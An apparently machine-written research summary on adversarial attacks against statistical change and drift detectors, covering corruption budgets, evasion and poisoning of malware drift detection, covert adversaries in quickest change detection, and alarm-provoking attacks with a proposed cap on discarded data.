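A limit on corruption at each step also can't describe a burst of fake data, because if every record in the burst may be fake, the limit has to allow complete corruption at any step. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), a study of rigged leaderboards, proves that a valid test is then no more likely to detect a real effect than to raise a false alarm. The paper instead calculates how much corruption a given claim could withstand. It also cites a 2024 result by Agrawal and colleagues that useful always-valid confidence intervals are impossible without a known limit on corruption.

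Attackers can target the detector itself. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so developers need to test the two together. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) analyses an adversary who knows the detector's required ARL and makes a smaller change when that ARL is higher. The classical delay formula then no longer applies, because it assumes that the size of the change doesn't depend on the ARL.

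An attacker might also provoke alarms to make a learner keep discarding good data. Ville's inequality gives no protection, because fake observations don't follow the null. Capping how much data the learner discards after each alarm would at least limit the damage.
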